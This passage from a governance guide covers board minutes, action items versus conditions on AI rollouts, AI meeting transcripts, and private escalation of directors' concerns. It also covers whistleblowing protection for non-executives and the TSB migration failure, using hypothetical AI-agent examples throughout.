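The main British guidance is *Minute taking* (2017) by ICSA, now the Chartered Governance Institute. It says minutes should include at least the key points of discussion, the decisions, the reasons where appropriate, and the agreed actions. The Institute's *What are minutes and why do we need them* adds that the aim is to document "what was done, not what was said".

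That advice is harder to follow when the most important thing directors did was to ask questions. The FCA and the NHS regulator of the time had both looked for evidence of challenge in minutes, according to ICSA. A minute-taker could oblige them by writing that "the board provided robust challenge", but nobody could check that sentence or learn anything from it. Take the energy supplier whose board was considering whether to let an AI agent answer customers without staff approval. A useful minute might read:

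> Directors asked how often the agent made serious errors with customers in debt. The chief operating officer reported 30 in about 1,600 replies since September, and 10 in about 78,400 replies to other customers. The board approved automatic replies to other customers from January. It did not approve them for customers in debt, because one serious error in about 53 replies was too many.

This entry is under 70 words long and does not name the director who asked the question. It records the reason for the decision and a figure that the board can compare with a new one at the next meeting.

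Recording a question can also count against directors. If the minutes show that someone asked about customers in debt but contain no answer, a court may conclude that the board knew of the problem and failed to pursue it. The chair should therefore make sure the minutes include the answer, or the date by which management will give one. A director whose concern remains unresolved can ask for that to be recorded.

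### Who may read the minutes later

Freshfields' *Board minutes* (2024) lists several outsiders who may obtain a company's minutes: opponents in litigation, regulators, buyers of the business, people who make freedom of information requests, and parliamentary committees. Public inquiries can also demand them. Outsiders often read the minutes years later, as they did at TSB and the Post Office. In July 2016 the Treasury Committee complained that one company's minutes often had too little detail to establish what had happened and were sometimes missing.

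Courts treat minutes clearly written at the time as good evidence. They give less weight to minutes that lawyers drafted before the meeting, and less still to stock phrases repeated from one set of minutes to the next. Freshfields adds that if the accuracy of the minutes is in doubt, a court will look at surviving notes and emails, and will reject later additions that do not fit the facts.

In the 2024 BHS judgment, the court found parts of the board minutes generic or formulaic, although the directors had taken legal and accounting advice. Mills & Reeve report that the records did not show that the board had discussed the various risks. According to Stevens & Bolton, the court gave even less weight to minutes drafted by outside lawyers than to the advice itself. A court would probably also find a sentence such as "the board considered the risks of AI" formulaic if it were repeated in six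 sets of minutes.

### What minutes reveal about influence

Researchers rarely get to read board minutes. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes span a year at each company, between 2007 and 2009, and record what each person said at a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

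| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Issues on which the board saw only one option | 99% |
| Decisions that departed wholly or partly from the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% |
| Decisions that were not unanimous | 3.3% |
| Issues on which the board asked for further information or an update | 8% |
| Issues on which the board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% |
| Meetings in which the board departed from the proposal, asked for more or took an initiative | 63% |

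The abstract of the 2011 paper gives 3.3 per cent as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but the text gives 2.5 per cent and reports 3.3 per cent as the rate of split votes. The journal version, *What do boards really do?* (2013), also gives 2.5 per cent for disagreement.

Directors could still have influence despite the low figure. They often argued before a vote, and those in the minority then voted with everyone else. In two of the companies, the board wanted the chief executive to make large cuts to the annual budget. One board insisted on a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the original budget, which a count of votes alone would record as agreement.

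Minutes also miss what happens outside the meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach used short interviews with directors as well as the minutes to describe one case, in which a chief executive stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the board as they got worse. Some directors eventually made it clear in private that the board wanted a change. The chief executive found another job, and the company announced an ordinary resignation.

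British minutes would show even less, because they normally leave out who said what. If the energy supplier's specialist director sends a written question about the September update and the chief operating officer withdraws the paper in response, the specialist has changed the outcome, but the minutes may not record it. Comparing each proposal with what the board finally approved is more informative than counting the questions in the minutes.

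Like UK companies, the Israeli companies each had a single board, usually of seven to ten directors, and the chief executive attended almost every meeting. But the law barred the chief executive from being a director. On a UK unitary board the chief executive and other executives vote, so open disagreement between the board and the chief executive is harder to define and may be rarer still. Ministers appointed the Israeli directors, who received between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the state wholly owned nine of the eleven companies. NHS trusts and other public bodies are probably the closest British equivalents.

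Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that earlier interviews with directors of large American companies gave a similar picture. They also expect better-paid directors to be more active. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the study covers only eleven companies and requests for information ranged from 1 per cent of issues at one company to 21 per cent at another.

### How an action item fails

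The Israeli boards did not always get the extra information they asked for. The researchers could not tell how often the boards received it, because management often supplied it outside the meeting. An action log is meant to prevent this uncertainty but can also hide it.

At the energy supplier, staff still approve the AI agent's replies to customers in debt. Internal audit's sample suggests that staff miss about one mistake in three, so the board asks for something to be done. The board meets six times a year, and the action item goes through three meetings.

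| Meeting | Entry in the action log | What has changed for customers |
|---|---|---|
| November | "Chief operating officer to look into staff checks on replies to customers in debt, with a view to including them in the rollout. Due January." | Nothing |
| January | "In progress. New date: March." | Nothing |
| March | "Complete. See paper 7." | Nothing. Paper 7 describes a new procedure, but staff are still too rushed to follow it |

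Someone can complete an action item to "look into", "review", "consider" or "monitor" a control without improving it. "Have a second person check every reply" is better because anybody can see whether it has happened.

In practice, the action also has the wrong owner. The log names a suitable executive, the chief operating officer, who has passed the work to a project manager. The project manager can write a procedure but cannot lower the hourly target that makes staff rush. An action needs an owner who controls the people, money or system that has to change. If that person delegates the work, directors should ask whether they also delegated the authority to make the change.

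Between meetings, the company handles about 1,670 cases from customers in debt. At the rates since September, staff would catch about 31 serious errors in that time and miss about 16, assuming they miss serious errors as often as other errors. If the control had improved by January, about 16 customers would have received a seriously wrong reply, such as a repayment plan they could not afford. When the date slips once, the weak control stays in place for four months and about 31 customers receive such a reply, but the log shows only a change of date.

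In March the control is still no better, because the board has accepted a document as proof that it works. Management may also treat the closed action as permission to include customers in debt in the rollout, since the log linked the two. Without any staff check, all of the agent's serious errors would reach these customers, about 280 a year compared with 94 now.

Someone other than the action's owner should confirm that the control has changed before the board closes the action. Internal audit could recheck 300 approved replies to customers in debt, which would take about 11 days to accumulate. If nothing had improved, the sample would contain about three serious errors on average, with only about a 6 per cent chance of containing none. The log should also keep the original due date next to the new one, so that directors can see the whole delay.

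### Conditions attached to approval

The board could instead have made its approval depend on a result. A rollout usually goes ahead even if nobody completes an action item, but it waits until a condition is met, so the executives who want it have a good reason to produce the evidence.

Two of the Israeli boards showed the difference when their chief executives asked them to approve expensive early retirement plans. One chief executive gave a total cost without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other provided detailed costs, but the directors still wanted to know which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them. They approved the plan only at the next meeting, after discussing the answers.

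The energy supplier's weak action could become a condition like this:

| | Weak action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Look into staff checks on replies to customers in debt | The agent may not send its own replies to any customer in debt, including in a trial, until it passes the test |
| Owner | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer; internal audit marks the test |
| Test | None | No serious error in 3,000 consecutive draft replies to customers in debt, all from the model version that will go live |
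| Date | Next meeting | 30 April |
| If missed | A new date | The proposal lapses, staff continue to approve replies, and management has to bring a new proposal to the board |

The figure of 3,000 comes from applying the rule of three to management's standard of one serious error in 1,000. Internal audit has to mark the agent's drafts before staff correct them. Marking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time. The cases would take almost four months to arrive, so the count would have to begin by about 10 January. At its present error rate, the agent would fail within days, so the team has to improve it first. If the supplier replaces the model during the test, the count starts again.

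An agent that made one serious error in every 3,000 cases, a third of the rate the standard allows, would still fail this test about 63 per cent of the time. The board could allow one serious error, but the test would then need about 4,750 cases and take nearly six months. Directors should choose between the two rules before the count begins, because a team that has just failed will easily find arguments for relaxing the rule.

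A narrow condition can cost little. If the savings are spread evenly across cases, excluding the 2 per cent that involve customers in debt would cost about £4,000 a month plus the auditor's time, while postponing the whole launch would cost £200,000.

Conditions can fail too. Management may call a wider rollout a "pilot", which is why the wording above covers trials. The board may waive the condition as the launch date approaches. It is entitled to, but the body that set the condition should make that decision, and the minutes should give the reason. The condition should specify only the result and leave the method to the executives.

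The board also needs something to withhold, such as its approval. Dotto's proposed good practices include board sign-off for high-risk AI deployments, which is the natural point to attach a condition. If the system is already live, the board can set a default that takes effect on a fixed date. For example, the agent could go back to drafting replies for staff to approve unless it passes the test by 30 April. This fallback works only if the company still employs enough people to approve the replies.

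### When an action item is enough

Most board requests do not justify holding up a project. If directors want a comparison of two suppliers' prices or a clearer chart in the next paper, an action item is quick and takes little effort. A board that attached conditions to everything would slow down harmless work, and management might start splitting proposals into pieces too small to need approval.

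Action items are also better for problems that cannot wait. Their due dates do not have to coincide with board meetings, so work can start within days. The condition above protects customers in debt from the rollout, but not from wrong replies while the test is running. A good action would cover that period: "From 1 December, the head of customer service will have a second person check every reply to a customer in debt. Internal audit will recheck 300 of them by 31 January." There are about 27 such replies a day, so the extra check would take a little over two hours a day. If the second person also caught two-thirds of the remaining mistakes, the number of serious errors reaching customers between meetings would fall from about 16 to about five.

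The log also helps part-time directors by putting a subject back on the agenda without anyone having to raise it, so a non-executive can return to an awkward matter without appearing to distrust the executive. Over time, it shows patterns of delay. If one executive's actions have slipped at four meetings in a row, that person may be overloaded, or may never have agreed that the work was necessary. The company secretary could list every action whose deadline has moved more than once, along with the original date.

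### When AI takes the notes

Experienced minute-takers told ICSA that writing the minutes takes at least as long as the meeting, and often two or three times as long. This makes AI tools that transcribe a meeting and draft a summary attractive. Company secretaries were slow to adopt them at first. In a 2024 poll cited in White & Case's *AI in the Boardroom*, 92 per cent of respondents had not used AI to help with minutes.

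The people who prepare minutes remain doubtful about AI summaries of board meetings. Dotto asked 73 governance professionals how confident they were that these summaries keep the "unique voice of leadership", and 60 gave scores low enough to count as detractors. That question is more about style than accuracy, but roundtable participants also said that summaries often lose context and nuance. This loss matters more when a director's doubt was the important part of the discussion.

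As well as minutes, a virtual meeting can now produce a recording, a transcript, a chat history, an AI summary and an automatic action list. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance*, published in November 2026, asks which of these records is authoritative if they differ. Clifford Chance, drawing on that guidance, recommends a written policy that treats AI transcripts and summaries as temporary aids. The minutes become the official record when directors approve them at the next meeting.

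Such a policy settles which document the company relies on, but it does not bind a court. Section 249 allows anyone to prove that the minutes are wrong, and a transcript could be the proof. Suppose the minutes record that the chief operating officer "confirmed" that staff could switch the agent off at night, but the transcript records the answer as "I think so". An opponent in litigation would emphasise the difference. The company secretary should compare the two documents before the board approves the minutes, bearing in mind that transcripts also omit remarks and attribute others to the wrong people.

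Many companies try to avoid the problem by deleting the AI material. Some of the organisations in Dotto's roundtables did so within 72 hours and certified the deletion, while others waited until the board had approved the minutes. Participants disagreed about whether a transcript is a formal record and whether deletion removes the legal risk, because copies may survive in a supplier's systems or an employee's files. In the accompanying survey, 22 respondents had a formal policy on keeping and deleting AI meeting data, 15 relied on informal practice, and 36 had no policy.

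Clifford Chance advises deleting the transcript once the board has approved the minutes. On a board that meets every two months, a 72-hour rule would destroy the transcript long before approval, so nobody could use it to settle a dispute about the draft. A short period can work if the company secretary circulates the draft within a day or two and directors correct it immediately. Otherwise it is safer to keep the transcript until approval, even though someone may ask for it in the meantime.

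Whatever retention period the company chooses, it must stop deleting relevant material once it contemplates litigation. Investigations, regulators' enquiries and requests for personal data can also require it to keep records. A serious AI incident may lead to any of these, so the company secretary should hear about it as soon as the chair does, so that automatic deletion can be switched off. Public bodies have less control over who sees the records they keep. The University of Exeter's *Meeting recording guidance* warns staff that recordings, transcripts and chat messages all come under the Freedom of Information Act, and the same applies to an NHS trust.

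Recording may also stifle candid discussion, as the Australian law firm Mallesons warns in *All above board*. A junior manager may be reluctant to tell the board that the project team ignored a test result if the exact words could turn up in court. Clifford Chance recommends turning the tools off for sensitive subjects, and giving one person the authority to do so if one comes up unexpectedly. In January 2026 it also pointed out that some tools can produce a summary without keeping a transcript or recording. This leaves less to disclose, but nobody can check the summary against what people said.

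If the energy supplier's board discusses whether it might later cut the team that approves replies, an AI tool summarising the meeting could record this as a decision to cut it. Clifford Chance warns that such a mistake could trigger duties to consult employees before the board has decided anything.

Automatic action lists need the same care. A tool may turn "we should probably look at that" into a task with an owner and a date that nobody agreed to, or record a condition as an ordinary action. ICSA's guidance says many company secretaries find it helpful if the chair sums up the outcome at the end of each item, when directors can correct it on the spot. For a condition, the chair should read out the test, the date and what happens if the company does not meet them.

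## Raising a concern privately and taking it further

A director may leave a meeting still worried because management did not answer a question, or may learn something between meetings that cannot wait for the next one. Private escalation means raising such a concern outside formal meetings, first with the executive responsible and then, if necessary, with people who have more authority.

### Why a private word can work

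An executive who concedes a point in a board meeting does so in front of the chief executive and the non-executives who help to decide their pay. On the phone, the same executive can admit that a paper relies on out-of-date tests and withdraw it without embarrassment. If the non-executive raising the concern has misunderstood the system, a call is also an easy way to find out.

Chief executives have their own reasons to welcome private disagreement. *Set up for a Fall* used surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. It linked heavy flattery of the chief executive, and agreement with their opinions, to a failure to change strategy when the company was doing badly. Further analysis suggested that this could prolong the poor results and make the chief executive more likely to be dismissed.

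Directors also learn what their colleagues think from private conversations. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a group that goes along with something almost none of its members support, because each takes the others' silence for agreement. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argued that directors of companies with poor results underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts about the strategy, so they keep quiet and the company persists with it. They based this on a survey of outside directors, the American equivalent of non-executives, at more than 200 midsized public companies.

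The Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrates the research with a group called PEERS. One board member finally objected to a plan that would have broken the law, and several others quickly said they were uncomfortable too. But the quarrel that followed between her and other members began the decline that ended the group. A few calls before the meeting might have revealed the shared doubts with less damage.

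When many non-executives privately share a doubt, one of them needs only a few calls to find an ally. Suppose five of a board's seven non-executives doubt an AI rollout. Each doubter has six non-executive colleagues, four of whom agree, so a doubter who rings two of them at random has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one ally.

The American survey is two decades old and concerns company strategy, so it cannot show how often directors hide doubts about AI. Votes are also a poor measure of doubt, because directors on the Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied often argued against a proposal and then voted for it. A chair should therefore not take a unanimous vote on an AI system as proof that everyone was persuaded.

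### The steps in order

The FRC's 2024 Code covers unresolved concerns in Provision 8, the senior independent director in Provision 12 and meetings without executives in Provision 13. The numbering is the same in the 2018 edition. The Code sets no order or deadlines for raising a concern. The steps below start with the person who can fix the problem fastest, and their time limits are suggestions.

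| Step | What it can achieve | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible executive | A missing fact, a correction or a withdrawn paper | No dated commitment after two working days |
| 2. Chief executive | An instruction to the executive, with staff and money to carry it out | The chief executive backs the executive without new evidence |
| 3. Committee chair | Time on the agenda, or a check by internal audit | The committee cannot act before the decision |
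| 4. Chair | A better paper, a postponed item or an extra meeting | The chair refuses, or is too close to the chief executive to judge |
| 5. Senior independent director | A second approach to the chair, from someone with standing to make it | The chair still refuses |
| 6. Non-executives alone | A shared view of how serious the concern is | They agree on a request to the board, or cannot agree |
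| 7. Independent professional advice | An answer to a disputed technical or legal question | The advice arrives, or the decision cannot wait for it |
| 8. Concern recorded in the minutes | A permanent record, and a last chance for management to answer | The harm continues |
| 9. Resignation statement | An explanation that every director receives | The board still does nothing |
| 10. Regulator | Powers to demand information and order changes | |

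A director should skip steps when the situation requires it. If an AI system may be injuring people, the director should tell both the chief executive and the chair the same day. If the chief executive is hiding the problem, the director should go straight to the chair. A regulator may also need to know early, long before anyone resigns.

Under the FRC's guidance, the chief executive should explain any difference of view among senior managers to the board in a balanced way before a final decision. If the head of AI opposes a launch that the chief operating officer supports, a non-executive can ask the chief executive to put both views to the board.

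When a committee and the board cannot settle a disagreement, the guidance gives the committee the right to report it to shareholders in the annual report. Directors often overlook this right. Few boards would want to publish a dispute about whether an AI control works, so the committee chair may be able to prompt a proper discussion just by mentioning it.

The guidance suggests that the senior independent director might intervene when the chair or chief executive is not addressing non-executives' concerns, when the two are particularly close, or when people are making decisions without the full board's approval. The last could happen if management lets an AI agent make payments when the board has approved it only for drafting.

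The chair holds meetings with the non-executives without the executives under Provision 13. The senior independent director leads meetings without the chair under Provision 12, at least once a year to appraise the chair and at other times as necessary. A director whose concern is about the chair needs a meeting led by the senior independent director. Neither kind is a board meeting, so the non-executives can agree there on what to ask for but cannot decide the matter. If colleagues have heard the evidence and still disagree, the director should consider whether those colleagues are right.

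A single director can ask for independent advice. The FRC makes the company secretary responsible for ensuring that directors can get it at the company's expense "where they judge it necessary". For an AI system, the best adviser may be an engineer who can test the system in three days, since a law firm would have to rely on management's description.

Under Provision 8, the minutes should record any concern about the running of the board or the management of the company that the directors cannot resolve. A useful entry states the problem and the missing evidence, for example that nobody has tested an AI agent since its last update. A vague entry such as "A director expressed reservations" would help neither the director nor the board.

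A non-executive who resigns with such a concern should give the chair a written statement to circulate to the board. The statement goes to the people who rejected the concern, and by resigning the director loses a vote and access to information. Resignation makes most sense when the director can no longer trust what management says, or when staying would suggest they support something they believe is wrong. They remain responsible after resigning for what they did, or failed to do, while on the board.

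The Code does not cover NHS foundation trusts. Each trust has a council of governors, which appoints and removes the chair and the other non-executives and holds them to account for the board's performance. A non-executive whose concern is about the chair can approach the lead governor.

### The case against going private

Private escalation can weaken a unitary board's collective responsibility for its decisions. If the specialist and the chief executive settle a dispute by phone, the other directors vote on the result without hearing the argument, even though they share responsibility for the decision. The call may also leave no record, in which case a director who later has to show reasonable care under section 174 can rely only on memory.

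Executives also have a legitimate complaint about being bypassed. A chief operating officer who discovers that a non-executive has been ringing the chief executive and the technical team may decide it is safer to tell non-executives nothing.

It is best to keep the private stage short and to record it. At the start, the director sets a date for bringing the matter to the whole board, such as the next meeting or ten working days later, whichever comes first. The director keeps a dated note of what they learned and from whom, what they asked for, what each person replied and when the next conversation will be. The note should stick to facts, because opponents in litigation may obtain it. The director also tells the executive before taking the concern to anyone more senior.

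This deals with the missing record and the unequal information, as long as the board hears what was wrong as well as what management has done about it. It deals less well with the damage to trust, because an executive may resent even an open approach to the chief executive, and sometimes the director has to accept that.

Raising a concern privately can end in a tribunal claim, as it did at Bradford Teaching Hospitals. Max McLean chaired the trust from 2019 to 2023 and left after his relationship with the chief executive broke down. He brought a whistleblowing claim, saying he had suffered for raising concerns, including about baby deaths. The tribunal dismissed the claim in May 2026. HSJ's *Former chair ‘sensationalised whistleblowing claim to oust CEO’* reports that the tribunal found he had "misrepresented and exaggerated" concerns as part of a campaign to remove the chief executive.

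According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), the tribunal objected that McLean had raised the deaths in the chief executive's appraisal and had taken too long to do so, having learned of the incidents in April 2021. The tribunal found no misconduct by the chief executive. McLean disputed several of its descriptions of his motives and conduct, and he denied asking NHS England to remove the chief executive.

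Few non-executives will end up in such a bitter dispute, but many will be tempted to hold back a concern about a system until they are discussing the person who runs it. Colleagues are then more likely to treat the concern as a personal quarrel. *Whistleblowing disputes* (2026), by the law firm Willans, advises organisations to handle a concern separately from any breakdown in the relationship and to record who received it, what they did and why. The director can help by raising the concern in a separate message within days of learning the facts.

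### Private sessions with staff

Directors are less likely to need private escalation if they regularly hear from the people who run and check AI systems without those people's bosses present. The FRC's guidance already recommends this for auditors, whom the audit committee should meet at least once a year without management, seeing the internal and external auditors separately. The head of internal audit should have access to the audit committee and the board chair where necessary, and often reports mainly to the audit committee's chair.

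A board can extend the practice to the CISO and the head of AI. It works best as a routine, such as ten minutes at the end of every second committee meeting. If sessions take place only when directors are worried, everyone will know that the person invited is about to criticise someone. Meeting the whole committee also avoids the problem that arises when an expert director works directly with the CISO and learns things the other directors do not.

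Good questions for these sessions make it easy to disagree with the official account:

- "What would this paper have said if you had written it alone?"
- "Which of our AI controls would you least like us to test tomorrow?"
- "Have you asked for money or people that you did not get?"
- "Is there anything you have told your boss that we should also know?"

Directors should only listen and ask questions. If the head of AI says that a monitor is unreliable, the committee chair can agree with them how to describe the source of the concern, then raise it with the responsible executive. Directors should not promise complete secrecy, because they may have to act on what they hear.

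### Protection for staff who speak up

The head of AI may be the only person who knows that a control has failed, and may depend on an executive who does not want the board to know. Under Provision 6 of the Code, staff should be able to raise concerns in confidence, and anonymously if they wish. The board should routinely review these arrangements and the resulting reports, and ensure that someone independent can investigate.

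The Code refers to the "workforce", which the FRC explains is broader than employees and might include agency workers and contractors. This matters for AI because contractors often build and test the systems. A board can ask whether they know about the speak-up line and whether anyone has ever used it to report an AI problem. If nobody has, people may have had nothing to report, or they may not trust the line.

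The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees and other workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including danger to health and safety, a breach of a legal obligation, and concealment of either. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A worker can claim compensation for harmful treatment, and dismissing an employee for such a disclosure is automatically unfair.

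Whistleblowing protection also covers chief executives. In *Dr Susan Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), an Employment Tribunal unanimously found that the trust had unfairly dismissed its former chief executive for whistleblowing, although she had formally resigned. But she brought her claims in 2023 and the judgment came in February 2025. Such protection compensates people long after they have lost their jobs, so a board that wants staff to speak up has to prevent retaliation.

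According to the whistleblowing charity Protect's *Get ahead of the curve for 2026*, FCA rules from 1 September 2026 cover how financial firms respond to misconduct such as bullying and retaliation against whistleblowers, and the accompanying guidance applies to most staff in all authorised firms. A non-executive who has been warned of a problem by a member of staff can also check for retaliation themselves by asking the company secretary, three months later, whether that person's job, pay or reporting line has changed, and why.

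### Whether whistleblowing law covers non-executives

A non-executive is not usually an employee, so they are protected only if they count as a "worker". Under the Act's main definition, a worker has a contract, agrees in it to do the work personally, and does that work for an organisation that is not a client or customer of their own business.

McLean later lost his case, but the Employment Tribunal's *Reserved Judgment at Preliminary Hearing* (2025) found that, as chair of an NHS foundation trust, he was a worker as well as the holder of a statutory office. He had signed two written contracts, and an eight-page job description set out most of his duties. The trust paid him a fixed £55,145 a year for about ten days a month. A deputy who chaired a meeting in his absence took on none of his other duties, so he could not send a substitute. One clause put the appointment outside the jurisdiction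 of employment tribunals, but the trust accepted that this did not prevent the claim.

Less formal roles are harder to classify. Mr Catt, a non-executive of Table Tennis England, received an honorarium for 10 to 15 days' work a year. Gaby Hardwicke, the law firm that acted in his appeal, reports in *Employment Rights of Non-Executive Directors* that the board passed a vote of no confidence and expelled him after he raised a series of concerns. In *Catt v English Table Tennis Association Ltd and Others* (2022), the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned a ruling on whether he was a worker and sent the question to a new tribunal. The other side had conceded that non-executives can in principle be workers, and the dispute was about whether he had a contract.

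Charity trustees are in a weaker position. McGlone (2026) reports in *Can a trustee of a charity get protection for whistleblowing* that a tribunal refused for the second time to give whistleblowing protection to Nigel MacLennan, a trustee of the British Psychological Society. The tribunal accepted that treating trustees differently from workers could be discriminatory, but found the difference justified. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and McGlone expected another appeal.

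Based on these cases, a paid non-executive of a listed company who has a detailed letter of appointment has a good argument that they are a worker. The argument is weaker for a director who invoices through a consultancy business, because the company might then count as that business's customer. The McLean ruling does not bind other tribunals, so no director can be sure that the law will protect them.

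Whistleblowing law may change. A government review's suggestions included widening the definition of "worker" or protecting anyone who raises a concern in the public interest, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) consultation opened on 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. On 14 October, the department opened a separate consultation on employment status, which could also affect who counts as a worker.

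Until then, it is prudent to write the first message as if the law applied, stating the facts, who could be harmed and any legal obligation the company may be breaking. This also makes the message more useful to the executive who receives it.

### Inside information in listed companies

An AI failure at a listed company can be inside information, which broadly means precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price if published. A bank that discovers its fraud model has been approving payments on stolen cards for months may hold inside information before it knows the full loss. Under the UK Market Abuse Regulation, the company must normally announce such information as soon as possible, although it may delay in limited circumstances if it can keep the matter confidential.

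This restricts whom a worried director may talk to. The director can normally share the information lawfully with someone who needs it to do their job, such as the chair, the company secretary or the company's lawyers, but telling a large shareholder, a journalist or a friend who understands AI may be unlawful. The director must not trade in the shares or encourage anyone else to do so.

The director is responsible for making sure the right people know about information that may be price-sensitive, while the company decides whether it is. A short call to the company secretary on the first day is enough. The company secretary can then get legal advice and start a list of those who know. Confidentiality may limit what the director puts in an email, but it is no reason to keep the matter from the chair.

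### Two weeks before a vote

The hypothetical listed insurer's AI agent settles 40,000 claims a year of up to £1,000 each. The board will vote on raising the limit to £5,000 on a Thursday in two weeks' time. The higher limit would add 10,000 claims a year, worth £25 million, and save £600,000 in staff costs. The draft paper relies on a monitor that rechecks some of the agent's decisions every night. The monitor has raised no alerts for ten weeks.

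The specialist director speaks to the head of AI on a call that the chief operating officer arranged. The head of AI discovered that morning that a supplier's update ten weeks ago had changed the format of the agent's records. The monitor has received no claims to check since then, and the dashboard is green because it counts only alerts. In those ten weeks the agent has settled about 7,700 claims for £4.6 million. The daily payment cap still works, but it would not catch small errors spread across many claims.

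The insurer treats the monitor as a material control. Under the board's reporting rule, the chairs of the audit and risk committees should hear of the failure within two working days, which means by Monday.

| Day | What the specialist does | Message | Decision point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Thursday | Writes a dated note, tells the head of AI what will happen next, then rings the chief operating officer and confirms by email | "The claims monitor has had no data for ten weeks. Please tell the two committee chairs by Monday, have staff check a sample of payments, and correct the board paper." | Has the executive agreed to all three? |
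| 1, Friday | Hears that the team will fix the monitor and that "nothing has gone wrong", so rings the chief executive; also alerts the company secretary | "Nobody can know that nothing has gone wrong. I'd like the board to hear this from you." | Is someone now checking payments? |
| 4, Monday | Learns at 5pm that staff are checking payments but neither committee chair has heard, so rings both | "A material control has failed, and the board is about to rely on it." | Can the committees get evidence before the vote? |
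| 6, Wednesday | Sees that the paper, due out tomorrow, has not changed, so rings the chair | "The paper says there were no alerts. It doesn't say that there were no checks. Please hold it until it does." | Will the whole board know the facts? |
| 7, Thursday | Reads the paper as soon as it arrives | None, if the paper is right | If it is wrong, go to the senior independent director |

On day 1 the chief executive deals with the immediate danger by ordering the manual checks. The specialist still takes the concern further, because without a corrected paper the other directors would vote on false information. Since the chief operating officer arranged the original call, everyone knows who revealed the fault. The specialist therefore asks the chief executive to make sure the head of AI does not suffer for it.

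On day 4 the chair of the audit committee asks internal audit to recheck 300 of the 7,700 payments. At 15 minutes each this takes 75 hours, or five working days for two auditors, so the results arrive on day 11. The auditors find that the agent should have refused 12 of the 300 claims, or 4 per cent. Given the sample size, the rate across all 7,700 payments is probably between 2 and 7 per cent.

If the wrongly paid claims are of average size, the insurer has lost about £185,000 in ten weeks. That is probably too little to move the share price, given its annual profit of £80 million, though nobody knew this on day 0. The errors are more serious for the proposal, because wrong payments of only 2.4 per cent of the extra £25 million would cancel the whole saving, and the agent's current rate is probably higher.

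Suppose the chair agrees on day 6 to hold the paper. The corrected version goes out the next day, ending the private stage after a week. At the meeting, the board makes the higher limit conditional on internal audit planting errors among the claims and the monitor catching them. Each month of delay costs £50,000 in lost savings.

If the chair refuses, the specialist rings the senior independent director on day 8, a Friday. They arrange a meeting of the non-executives on the evening of day 11, when the audit results are ready. If most of the non-executives want to postpone the item, the senior independent director tells the chair on day 12, which leaves two days to change the agenda. If most are content to go ahead, the specialist should ask why and consider their reasons.

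The board might still vote on day 14 to raise the limit. The specialist would then vote against it and ask for the minutes to record the concern that the monitor had checked nothing for ten weeks and that an audit had found about one payment in 25 was wrong. Even if the specialist loses the vote, the private stage will have achieved its purpose, because the whole board will have seen the evidence. The specialist should also ask who is telling the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority about the failed control, and by when. If nobody is, the specialist should next ask a lawyer whether to tell the regulators directly.

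## How boards missed technology failures at TSB and the Post Office

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that immediately had problems, although its board had overseen the project for more than two years. In July 2013 the board of the state-owned Post Office discussed doubts about Horizon, the accounting system whose data the organisation had used to prosecute people who ran its branches. Both boards depended on a supplier's technology that the directors could not examine themselves, though neither system was AI.

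### How TSB set its timetable

Lloyds Banking Group separated TSB from the rest of its business in 2014 but still ran TSB's computer systems, under a contract that could last until 2024. TSB could leave early by having another company run a copy of the Lloyds system (the "carve-out") or by moving to a different system. In December 2014 an outside assessment recommended the carve-out, and the board agreed. Three months later the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB. Sabadell expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a British version of its own platform, which its IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

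The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB describes how the migration date came before the plan. Sabadell wanted to finish the migration by the end of 2017, and the planners worked backwards from that date. They told the board that the plan was "aspirational". A comparison of the options estimated that the carve-out would take up to four years and the migration two. The evidence for the two-year estimate was the plan itself and the fact that the date had already been announced to the market.

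In March 2016 the board received a full plan with a launch date of 5 November 2017. TSB was already three months late in defining what the system had to do, but it kept the date. Testing then fell further behind, and on 20 September 2017 executives told the board that TSB would not be ready. They admitted that the November date had been "based on very little information".

Nine days later TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018, again publishing a date before the board had approved a plan. The board approved the new plan on 24 October, with 15 principles for a safe migration. Three of them required TSB to run fewer stages of work at the same time, complete a clean trial of the data transfer before any dress rehearsal, and repeat earlier tests once the system was stable. By January the risk function was warning executives that TSB would struggle to keep to any of these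 three if it launched in April. Directors discussed the departures from the principles at an audit committee meeting that month, and the April launch stayed in the plan.

The board had always said that TSB would not migrate until it was ready, and had already postponed the migration once. But by early 2018 another delay had become harder, because TSB needed to migrate by June to keep its method of calculating capital, and in February Sabadell told investors that the launch would take place on 21 April.

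### The decision to go live

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | SABIS writes to TSB that it is confident the platform will be ready, with some tests still to finish |
| 8 | The risk function stops overseeing the project, at the executives' request |
| 10 | The board agrees to give Lloyds notice, which ends the carve-out option |
| 13 | The Prudential Regulation Authority tells TSB that it is worried about unfinished functions and inadequate testing |
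| 17 | TSB receives the final test report, and the chief information officer certifies that SABIS is ready |
| 18 | The board considers the recommendation to proceed and gives a sub-committee the power to approve the launch |
| 19 | The sub-committee approves it |
| 20–22 | TSB migrates, and customers start having problems almost at once |

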